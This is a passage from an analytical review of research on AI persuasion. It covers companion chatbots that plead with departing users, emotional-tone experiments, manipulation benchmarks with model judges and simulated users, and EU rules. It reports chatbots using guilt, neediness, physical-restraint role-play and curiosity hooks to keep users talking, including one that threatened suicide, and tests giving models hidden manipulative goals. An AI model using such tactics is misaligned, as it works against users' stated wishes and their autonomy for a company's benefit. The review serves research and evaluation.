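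Some of the published statistics are inconsistent as well. The paper gives an effect size of 0.41 for the differences between framings (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation the framing accounts for). The accompanying test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies a value of 0.19:

(4 × 28.41) / (4 × 28.41 + 476) = 0.19

The paper also gives two correlations between manipulation strength and the index, 0.71 and 0.90, without explaining the difference. The effect would be substantial even at the lower values, but the errors make independent replication more important.

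### Facts and political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that information is the main influence on people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants in total, in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, including telling stories, appealing to moral values and supplying facts and evidence. One basic instruction only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

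Models told to supply information moved opinions by an average of 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 points for models given the basic instruction. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 points. Two strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

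Strategies that led the models to make more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise.

In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, AI agents persuaded these voters effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

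AI may persuade people without making them think. Where the methods tested by Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Petty and Cacioppo noted that the sheer number of arguments can also work as a cue. A user who meets 25 claims in ten minutes may examine them all, or she may decide that anyone with so much evidence must be right. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give some people strong claims and others the same number of weak ones.

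Facts can also alarm people. A model's list of the effects of a nuclear war may frighten readers more than a sentimental story would. The experiments compared the instructions given to the models, so they do not show whether the informative conversations were calmer than the others.

The result for information applies to opinions and may not extend to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, compared eight strategies in their 2026 petition experiments. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation on another topic. Across the eight strategies, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with the effect on attitudes and at −0.16 with the effect on signing.

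Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who did. For supporters, the conversation may have served as a reminder or an opportunity to sign a petition they already agreed with, which would not require bypassing their judgement.

### Experiments that varied emotional tone

One of the eight strategies in the petition experiment was "emotional activation". Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to stir up empathy and moral outrage by using vivid images, asking people to imagine another person's situation, and describing the issue as an injustice. About 1,000 people talked to a model with these instructions. To sign the petition, they had to enter their names and email addresses, so the experiment measured real compliance with a request.

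Emotional activation significantly increased signing compared with the neutral conversation, but so did every other strategy. Letting the model choose among all the techniques was most effective, raising signing by 23.7 points. Helping people make a concrete plan raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6. If the groups were equally large, the published averages imply that emotional activation and the three other strategies in the middle of the ranking raised signing by about 19 points on average.

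Emotional activation may have got slightly more signatures than information, but the difference was at most 4.4 percentage points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error for comparing two strategies is roughly four points, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

To check whether the strategies had their intended effects, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced the state that each strategy was meant to produce. The strategies broadly produced those states. But feeling empathy or outrage is different from being highly aroused. A person can feel deep sympathy for a child in poverty while calm. Participants also gave these ratings after deciding whether to sign the petition, and signing a petition about an injustice might make someone remember feeling more outraged.

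The other strategies also had emotional content. One involved asking people to imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. The instructions for the fact-based strategy included making the case for the "importance and urgency" of the cause. The experiment therefore had no calm version of the emotional appeal for comparison.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) varied tone more systematically, using eight chatbots, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. In a three-minute chat, each chatbot asked for a donation to an invented wildlife charity. The emotional versions told personal stories full of grief or joy, and the rational ones cited research and statistics. The 360 participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

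After the decision, participants used a set of simple drawings to rate how pleasant and how aroused they felt. Pessimistic chatbots clearly lowered the pleasantness ratings, by 1.85 points. The study measured people's own arousal, as a test of the popular claim requires, but found no significant difference in it between the eight chatbots.

Donations differed little as well. Emotional chatbots did not raise significantly more or less than rational ones. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, with a p-value of 0.05. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they tested three contrasts. If none of the three had any effect, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one would reach that level:

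1 − 0.95³ = 0.14

Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language could exploit negative feelings, which they call an "affective dark pattern". They suggest that people may donate to relieve a bad mood, but acknowledge that they did not test whether mood caused the donations. Even if it did, the result would be about unpleasant feelings rather than arousal.

The study also shows that correlations between feelings and behaviour can mislead. People who felt better gave more, by €0.52 for each point of pleasantness, but the chatbots that made people feel worse raised slightly more money. Donating may have made people feel good, or cheerful people may be more generous whatever a chatbot writes. People also gave €0.29 more for each point of arousal, but this does not show that arousal increased donations, because the researchers had not made them more aroused.

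The emotional and rational chatbots were less distinct than the researchers intended, which limits what comparing them can show. In a separate check with 193 people, participants usually recognized an emotional chatbot as emotional. But when a chatbot was both pessimistic and rational, fewer than half recognized it as rational, perhaps because its gloomy tone seemed emotional. The money was also not the participants' own, which may have made them more generous with every chatbot.

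### Which experiments tested arousal

Leaving aside the experiments on companion chatbots that plead with departing users, none of the others did all three of these things: raise arousal in randomly chosen participants, confirm that it had risen, and measure what those participants then did. The table shows how close each one came.

| Experiment | What the researchers randomized | Check on feelings | Behaviour |
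|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Instructions to use manipulative cues | None reported | Petitions and use of a bonus |
| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden goal, list of tactics | None reported | Hypothetical choices only |
| Shen and colleagues | Hidden goal with tactics, personalization | None reported | None |
| Asif and colleagues | Urgent or neutral responses | Emotion inferred from later comments | Following the AI's suggestion, without published rates |
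| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Persuasion strategy | None reported | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Emotional activation and seven other strategies | Reported emotion, after the decision | Real petition signatures |
| Genç and colleagues | Optimism, authority and emotional style | Arousal, after the decision, with no detectable difference | Donations from virtual money |

The 2026 petition experiment comes closest to testing the claim, because it produced the intended feelings and measured a real action. Its results are consistent with emotional appeals helping people act on views they already hold. They do not support the stronger claim that emotion is an especially powerful way to get people to comply, since making a plan and building up small commitments worked at least as well. The experiment also did not test whether emotion changes how carefully people deliberate. Someone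 who signs in outrage may have thought carefully about why she is outraged, and the researchers did not measure whether strong arguments persuaded participants more than weak ones.

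## Companion chatbots that plead with users who are leaving

Companies design companion chatbots for friendship or romance. When a user says goodbye, some of these chatbots reply that they need the user or that the user is leaving too soon. These replies are emotional and make a simple request to stay, so they seem like a convenient way to test whether emotional messages make people comply.

Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp reported the main evidence in 2025, from three experiments and an audit of companion apps.

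### How often the apps plead

The researchers first examined real conversations from three apps and found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left, which gave the app a farewell to answer.

For the audit, they had GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges it sent a standard goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times with each of six apps and looked for six tactics in the replies:

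- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something she will miss
- implying that her departure hurts the chatbot
- pressing her with questions
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, as if she needed permission to go

At least one tactic appeared in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, used none.

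The widely quoted average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish. Across all six apps, 374 of 1,200 replies (31 per cent) used a tactic. The paper's abstract gives the 37 per cent next to the total of 1,200, which makes it easy to misread, and the closing discussion rounds the figure up to "nearly half". De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, later summarised the research and put the figure at over a third for leading apps.

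The figure also includes some fairly mild remarks. The most common tactic, in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. About a quarter of the five apps' replies used one of the other tactics.

Every conversation was new, so the pleading did not depend on a long relationship. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the pleading may reflect a clingy character rather than a company's plan to keep users.

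### What the pleas did

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. They told everyone to choose one of three farewells, send it and wait for the reply. After that, participants could click a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who stayed received a small bonus for the extra time, but they didn't know this in advance.

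Each person received one of six replies at random. The table shows participants' average behavior afterwards, and the last column gives the standardized effect on time compared with the neutral reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words | d for time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral: a friendly goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 | – |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 | 1.02 |
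| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 | 0.60 |
| Restraint: grabbing the user's arm and writing "No, you're not going" | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 | 0.52 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 | 0.44 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 0.38 |

All five manipulative replies increased all three measures. The largest effect, given in the abstract as "up to 14x", is the increase in messages relative to the neutral group: (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 = 14.7. It is large mainly because people who received the neutral reply sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the curiosity hook kept people for another 82 seconds and the needy plea for another 26.

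The neediest plea had the smallest effect on every measure, while the most effective reply expressed no distress. If emotional force kept people in the conversation, the results should have been closer to the opposite. But the researchers didn't measure arousal, so the order of the replies in the table may not match how strongly they agitated people.

Besides being less emotional, the neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others left participants something to answer, and participants had to stay to hear Jessie's "one more thing." A calm reply that ended with a question might also have kept people longer.

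### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the treatment's effect on behaviour came through each feeling. This method multiplies the change in a feeling that the treatment produces by the change in behaviour associated with each one-point increase in that feeling.

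Curiosity partly explained the hook's effect on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. The needy plea appeared to make people less curious and so reduce the time they would otherwise have stayed. Anger partly explained the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that people protested in short bursts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

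A significant mediation result can still explain very little. In a second experiment, which again tested the curiosity hook after a 15-minute chat, the hook raised curiosity from 52.45 to 67.70 on a 100-point scale. The published results imply that each point went with about 0.407 extra seconds:

15.25 × 0.407 = 6.2 seconds

If the hook kept people for about 82 extra seconds, as in the first experiment, measured curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of that time. Some people may have asked what Jessie wanted to say because that is the usual reply to such a remark.

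Mediation analysis also can't prove that the feelings caused the behaviour. The researchers randomized only the replies, and, as in the petition experiment, participants rated their feelings afterwards. Someone who spent two minutes arguing with Jessie may have become angry during the argument rather than before it.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, 50 for each manipulative reply. In 75.4 per cent of them, people said again that they were leaving. About 43 per cent were polite, 31 per cent continued out of curiosity and 15 per cent reacted negatively. Some conversations fit more than one description.

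Everyone who answered the curiosity hook showed curiosity, compared with 2.1 per cent of those who answered the needy plea. More than half of those who answered the plea were polite, and about a fifth pushed back. The restraint message provoked the most hostility, at 32.6 per cent, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Some people who answered it still offered to come back later.

### Why staying is not complying

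The needy plea asks the user not to leave. A user who replies "Sorry, I have to go" and closes the app has refused, but the experiment still records another message, a few more words and several more seconds. Suppose 70 of 100 users answer the plea with one message refusing it, and the other 30 leave without replying. None of them did what the chatbot asked, yet the average is 0.70 messages per person, three times the figure for the neutral reply.

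Anger makes the problem worse. Some people resisted the pushier replies, as reactance theory would predict, but they did so by writing more, so their resistance raised the engagement score used to measure success. Likewise, the savings customer from earlier would count as highly engaged if she sent the bank's chatbot five messages telling it to stop asking about her money.

The curiosity hook comes closer to producing compliance, because people who wrote "Sure what is it?" agreed to hear one more thing. That is a very small request, though, and agreeing to it doesn't require poor judgement. The experiment shows that a chatbot can delay people's departure, but it provides little evidence that arousal makes them comply. The researchers didn't measure arousal in general or how carefully people thought, and they had told participants to say goodbye.

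### Longer chats and costs to the company

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 1,160 participants to represent the US population. Participants chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes, said goodbye, and then received the curiosity hook or a neutral reply. The hook again increased how long they stayed and how many messages and words they wrote, and its effect was practically the same after short and long chats.

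This replicates the strongest result, but it comes from the same team and tests only one tactic. A participant in the first experiment had posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on a forum for the recruitment platform's study participants, so some later participants may have known what to expect.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with an invented companion app and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy plea and 74 after the restraint message. The plea and the restraint message also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think someone should sue the company. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

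People who imagine using an app may react differently from people who use one, but the results suggest that a company could extend a chat by half a minute and still lose the customer. An evaluation that ended with the chat would measure the extra conversation but not whether the customer later left.

In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the curiosity hook. Participants in the third experiment did rate the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but that didn't make them want to leave the app. De Freitas's 2026 summary adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people engaged when they perceive an intent to manipulate them, so recognizing the tactic may offer some protection.

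### Users with a longer attachment

People can't form much of an attachment in fifteen minutes, and a plea may affect them differently after a year of daily conversation. De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that pleas exploit people's urge to look after someone in distress. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also feels that she is abandoning someone who needs her.

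This could explain why neediness worked poorly and guilt played no detectable part among strangers. In a survey De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. He predicts that pleas will keep users longer if experimenters first strengthen their attachment, for instance through repeated conversations. This prediction has not been tested.

Users' accounts make it plausible that emotional pleas make people more likely to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting their companion, and reports that some companions replied they felt hurt or afraid.

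In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, some for more than a year. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another told her companion that she wanted to break up, and it threatened suicide. She was frightened and afterwards was afraid to try another AI relationship.

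Both women's relationships ended anyway, so these cases show distress and hesitation rather than lasting compliance. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a book character with a mental illness, which may explain the threat better than any design for keeping users. Chen and Hiniker recruited people online, including some who had already posted about their relationships, and had no comparison group. Their study can show that such pleas happen and can distress users, but not how often they work.

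Larger studies of companion use don't isolate the effect of pleading. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. But a user who is in love with a chatbot has reasons to keep talking whether or not it pleads. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used chatbots intensively at the start of the study tended to still do so at the follow-up, which could reflect habit, loneliness or enjoyment.

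A randomized trial gives some reason to doubt that most people keep using companion chatbots for long. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered the follow-up survey had used it after the study ended, and six were still using it. The chatbot was no more habit-forming than the word games. The participants had not sought out a companion, so the result may not apply to people who had.

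### Delaying an exit as a harm

A plea can wrong the user even if it doesn't agitate her or cloud her judgement. She has said she wants to leave, and the company's product works against that for the company's benefit. In the experiments, people who stayed longer did not stay because they were enjoying themselves more. If the chatbot has no needs, "I need you" is false, which makes the plea manipulative if manipulation is a kind of trickery. If manipulation is instead a kind of pressure, the plea is manipulative because it makes leaving unpleasant.

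A 26-second delay from a single mild remark is arguably trivial, since friends also say "leaving already?" and the user can simply close the app. But a company can repeat the remark to every user every day. If users said goodbye a million times a day, and 37.4 per cent of the replies each delayed them by 26 seconds, they would lose about 2,700 hours daily. The experiments also suggest that many people feel they must answer politely before closing a chat, even when they know they are talking to software.

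The delay can also cost users money. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and that winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. An app can obstruct an exit without emotional language. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Games with My Heart* that whenever a user closes a chat in the app HiWaifu, a pop-up invites them to talk to similar characters.

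Some researchers already treat letting users leave freely as a requirement in its own right. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, recommends that companions express no jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test, checks whether a chatbot respects a user's wish to leave. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) classifies cliffhangers and guilt-inducing language as undesirable, whether or not they keep users talking.

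According to Karpas, most US state bills on chatbot safety instead focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, who studies chatbot design at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding as they would to a person.

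## What current AI manipulation tests measure

Because developers have to decide on a model's release before the public has used it, researchers have built tests that examine what the model writes, often in conversations where a second model plays the user. Only some of these tests count urgency and emotional pressure as manipulation.

### From a taxonomy to a list of cues

Google DeepMind's tests build on a taxonomy that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) published in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to influence what users think or do, exploits biases or misrepresents information, and is likely to weaken the quality or independence of users' decisions. A tester can find a false statement by reading the output, but whether the output weakens decisions depends on its readers, so the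 third condition relies on the deliberation link.

El-Sayed and colleagues' overview of manipulative strategies includes fearmongering, threats, pressure to conform and gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or perception). It has no entry for urgency or guilt. They argue that good decisions take relevant feelings into account, and note that guilt makes people more likely to agree while anger sometimes makes them argue back.

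Akbulut and colleagues later drew up the eight cues they count in a model's responses, with advice from outside experts. The cues include false urgency and appeals to guilt. They define false urgency to include pressuring people to act by emphasising a limited timeframe, so the savings message "the offer closes tonight" could count even if it is true.

Their definition of an appeal to fear is narrower, because the message has to exaggerate a real danger or invent one. "You are losing money every hour" is true of a customer whose savings earn 3 per cent instead of 4, but on £10,000 she loses about a penny an hour. People might disagree about whether to label the sentence an exaggeration or a fact.

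### What the benchmarks count

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's brand, befriending users to retain them, dishonestly reinforcing their opinions, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it. None of the six covers urgency, fear or guilt, so the test could miss the urgent savings message. On average, 48 per cent of conversations contained the behaviour being tested, but this is not the rate in ordinary use, because the prompts were written to provoke it.

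*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) examined conversations between two models for 15 unethical strategies. A third model scored each strategy 0 if absent, 1 if the evidence was unclear and 2 if clearly present. Deception and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the simulated user's weaknesses, its average score for emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, even on tasks with an ethically neutral goal. The model evidently adapted its tactics to the description, but the test doesn't show that those tactics would work on a real person.

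The same model refused most of the harmful tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in the ones it accepted. Liu and colleagues scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so they compared the models on different sets of tasks.

*CogManip* scores 15 strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail, across 1,000 scenarios. It describes false urgency as creating "groundless panic", so a genuine deadline presumably wouldn't count, although it could under Google DeepMind's definition. The researchers also gave each model a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. The scores therefore measure how a model behaves when given such an objective, which may differ from how it behaves when a customer asks about savings accounts.

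### How a model labels the cues

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model, known as a judge, to label whether each response from other models contained each of the eight cues. They gave the judge instructions with a few labelled examples.

They checked the judge by comparing its labels with people's. It was right on 94.8 per cent of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, drawn from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labels only 57.3 per cent of the time, and about three in ten of its flags were wrong. The harder set left out obviously harmless responses, so the judge should do better on ordinary conversations.

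For a small sample of hard cases, the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and people without specialist training. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than untrained people are. But 0.15 is still very low, and no judge can be reliably right about whether a response contains a cue if people can't agree on it.

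Even an accurate judge can distort the counts when cues are rare:

observed rate = true rate × share of cues caught + (1 − true rate) × share of clean responses wrongly flagged

Suppose the judge catches 94 per cent of the responses that contain a cue and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that don't. The published results for the clear examples imply roughly these error rates for a single cue. The judge flagged 8.8 per cent of responses when the model had no instructions to manipulate, and 30.3 per cent when it did. The true rates would then be:

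without instructions: (0.088 − 0.05) / (0.94 − 0.05) = 4.3 per cent

with instructions: (0.303 − 0.05) / (0.94 − 0.05) = 28.4 per cent

More than half of the flags in the group without instructions would be mistakes. The instructions would have made cues nearly seven times as common, rather than the roughly three and a half times that the published rates imply. If the judge missed cues but never raised false alarms, both rates would fall by the same proportion and the ratio between them would stay the same.

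A single accuracy figure can hide such errors. People who checked the labels in the study by Liu and colleagues found 92.6 per cent of them correct. But if a strategy appears in only five of every 100 conversations, a judge can be right 95 per cent of the time by never reporting it.

The judge's scores also depend on its instructions. *CogManip* tells the judge that a single extra sentence of empathy can be manipulation and that it should not "give 0 lightly". The judge also reads the tested model's private reasoning, which may reveal a purpose that the user can't see. Its total scores correlated with human scores at 0.459, which means that one accounts for about 21 per cent of the variation in the other. Before calculating this, the researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread, because some people scored much more harshly than others. The correlation therefore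 can't show whether the judge's scores are too high overall.

One result suggests that the test may sometimes count caution as manipulation. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores for fabrication and emotional blackmail fell, but those for obfuscation and feigned neutrality rose. The researchers suggest that the model may simply have worded its answers more carefully.

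Judges can also favor some models over others. Kran and colleagues used three models as judges, partly to guard against this, and found that Google's Gemini rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

### Simulated users

To simulate a user, researchers give a model a character and instructions on how to react. This lets them run thousands of conversations cheaply without exposing anyone to manipulation. But if the instructions describe how the character reacts to pressure, the results will partly reflect those instructions.

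Liu and colleagues described one of their simulated users, "Anxious", as susceptible to urgent offers that promise quick solutions. A model judge rated GPT-4o's persuasion at 3.96 out of 5 with this user and 2.76 with one described as resilient. This shows that the simulated users behaved roughly as described, but it is not evidence that anxious people give in to urgent offers.

*CogManip* scripts the simulated user even more directly, telling it to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the AI targets its weaknesses. The judge then rates how well the user resisted. Resistance had a correlation of −0.81 with emotional blackmail and −0.59 with false urgency. These figures may overstate the link between pressure and compliance, because the same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance in a single answer, and detecting a tactic may have lowered the resistance score it gave. The correlations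 also come from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averages often correlate much more strongly than individual conversations do.

Using simulated users can change how often a model manipulates, as well as how successful it appears to be. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the share of responses containing a manipulative cue rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it wasn't. They think the main reason is that simulated users converse differently from people. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved, which may account for some of the gap.

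There is little direct evidence on whether simulated users respond to emotional pressure as people do. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) repeated two persuasion tests with a different model playing the user and got similar rankings of the persuaders, but both models could still respond differently from people. In another test, where models tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, changing the person's character partly reversed the ranking.

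Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite a review in which human checks strongly supported automated tests that score arguments, but gave mixed support to those that measure changes in belief or behaviour. When Shen and colleagues asked models to predict real people's belief changes, some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

### A low score can mean refusal

Dementaviciute and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of automated tests, running nine of them on the same fifteen models, including some released in 2026. They used rank correlation to measure how closely each pair of tests agreed on the order of the models. The average correlation was 0.25 among the eight tests that gave stable results, and 0.03 among the three of those that involved manipulation. The second figure is rough because three tests give only three pairs to compare, but it gives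 no reason to think that the manipulation tests measure a single ability.

Models' rankings differ between tests partly because the researchers gave a refusal the same score as a failed attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. In one manipulation test, the model has to trick a simulated user into saying a code word, and Claude refused every game.

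OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but when asked to argue for false claims, it corrected them in 64 per cent of its texts. When it did argue for a false claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A low score can therefore come from a model that usually declines to manipulate people but could do it very well if someone found a way round its refusals. Leaving refusals out raised the average agreement between the eight tests only to 0.34, so refusals explain only part of the disagreement.

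### What developers report

Developers have published different kinds of evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, to cover models that could cause severe, large-scale harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro later that year, it reported results from experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues then added the cue counts, so Google has published both for that model.

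OpenAI's 2024 MakeMePay test measures an outcome, but with simulated people. The tested model plays a con artist who asks another model for a donation, and the score depends on how much that model gives. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would instead set rules for how people may use its models and investigate misuse.

In a study Anthropic published in 2024, people rated how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. The study measured belief, but not compliance or the use of manipulative cues.

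### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative AI systems only if they meet all three of the following conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

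A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only when a system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but its conditions don't include impaired decisions.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these bans distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge for themselves. So an honest warning would not break the law simply because it frightened someone.

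If a bank's chatbot invents a deadline and a customer moves her savings to a safe account with a better rate, the technique is deceptive and may have changed her decision, but it probably hasn't caused her significant harm. The harm condition is much easier to meet if the same message leads her to put her pension into a worthless investment, though a regulator would still have to show that the message impaired her ability to decide.

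The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, also from 2025, is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign up to that chapter must assess several risks, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This includes influence through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect it. The table compares how these tests and rules treat the three links in the popular claim.

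| Test or rule | Message raises arousal | Arousal reduces deliberation | Less deliberation raises compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting alarm as an attack on reasoning | Assumes it | Assumes it | Does not need it |
| Simulated users with scripted weaknesses | Cannot measure human arousal | Cannot measure human deliberation | Partly writes the result into the instructions |
| Google DeepMind's experiments with people | Do not measure it | Do not measure it | Measure actions, but not why people took them |
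| Article 5 ban on manipulative techniques | Does not require it | Requires impaired decisions, whatever the cause | Requires a changed decision and actual or likely significant harm |
| Code of practice | Does not require it | Does not require it | Covers changes in belief or behaviour, whatever the cause |

### The case for and against counting cues

Developers can count cues before release, repeat the count for every new version and examine far more conversations than they could afford to run with people. They can also find rare behaviour that an experiment with a few hundred participants would miss.

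The moral argument is that manipulation can wrong someone even if it fails. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which results from what a person is persuaded to believe or do, from process harm, which lies in how a model tries to persuade them. They argue that people agree more readily about process harm, because the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another. For example, an AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight.

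They also argue that preventing process harm will prevent many bad outcomes, because people choose less well when someone exploits their biases. But the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues give little support for using cue counts to predict people's behaviour. A model that uses half as many cues as another may be just as influential. Training models to lower the count may teach them to avoid the listed phrases but persuade people with calm, well-written falsehoods.

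The argument from process harm is also stronger for an invented deadline than for an accurate but frightening warning, because an invented deadline is a lie whether or not it alarms anyone. A test that counts both as "emotional pressure" could penalise a model for truthfully telling a customer that her bank is about to fail.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. A regulator doesn't have to prove that any customer panicked, thought less or bought anything. AI testers could apply the same standard by giving the model the real terms of an offer and counting how often it invents a deadline.

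## How to test whether arousal causes compliance

A new study could add to the experiments on persuasive AI by alarming randomly chosen people, confirming that they are alarmed, and recording what they then do with real money. The two savings messages are a good starting point, but both should mention the deadline so that it can't explain a difference in switching.

### Two messages with the same facts

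Suppose each participant earns £10 for a short task. The money stays in a study account for ten days and earns 3 per cent a day in simple interest, which brings it to £13. A chatbot then offers a different account. The calm message is:

"This account pays 4 per cent a day and yours pays 3. Over ten days that is £1 more interest. The offer is open until midnight. If you would like to move your money, the form is below."

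The alarming message is:

"You are losing money! This account pays 4 per cent a day and yours pays 3. Over ten days you lose £1 in interest. The offer closes at midnight. Use the form below before it is too late!"

Both messages have 38 words and give the same rates, gain and deadline, and the deadline is real. Tone is the first factor in the experiment.

The second is whether the offer is good. For half the participants it is, and switching leaves them with £14. For the other half the new account charges a £3 fee, so switching leaves them with £11. The fee appears only in the terms, one click away, so the messages can be the same for both halves.

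The third factor is a real time limit. Half the participants have until midnight and can close the page and come back. The others have 40 seconds after the message appears. The terms then disappear, but yes and no buttons stay on the screen for five more seconds. Without those extra seconds, people who were still reading would count as refusals, which seems to have happened in the shortest condition of the card experiment by Sugden and colleagues. A pilot study should confirm that nearly everyone can read the message and answer in time, but that few can also study the terms.

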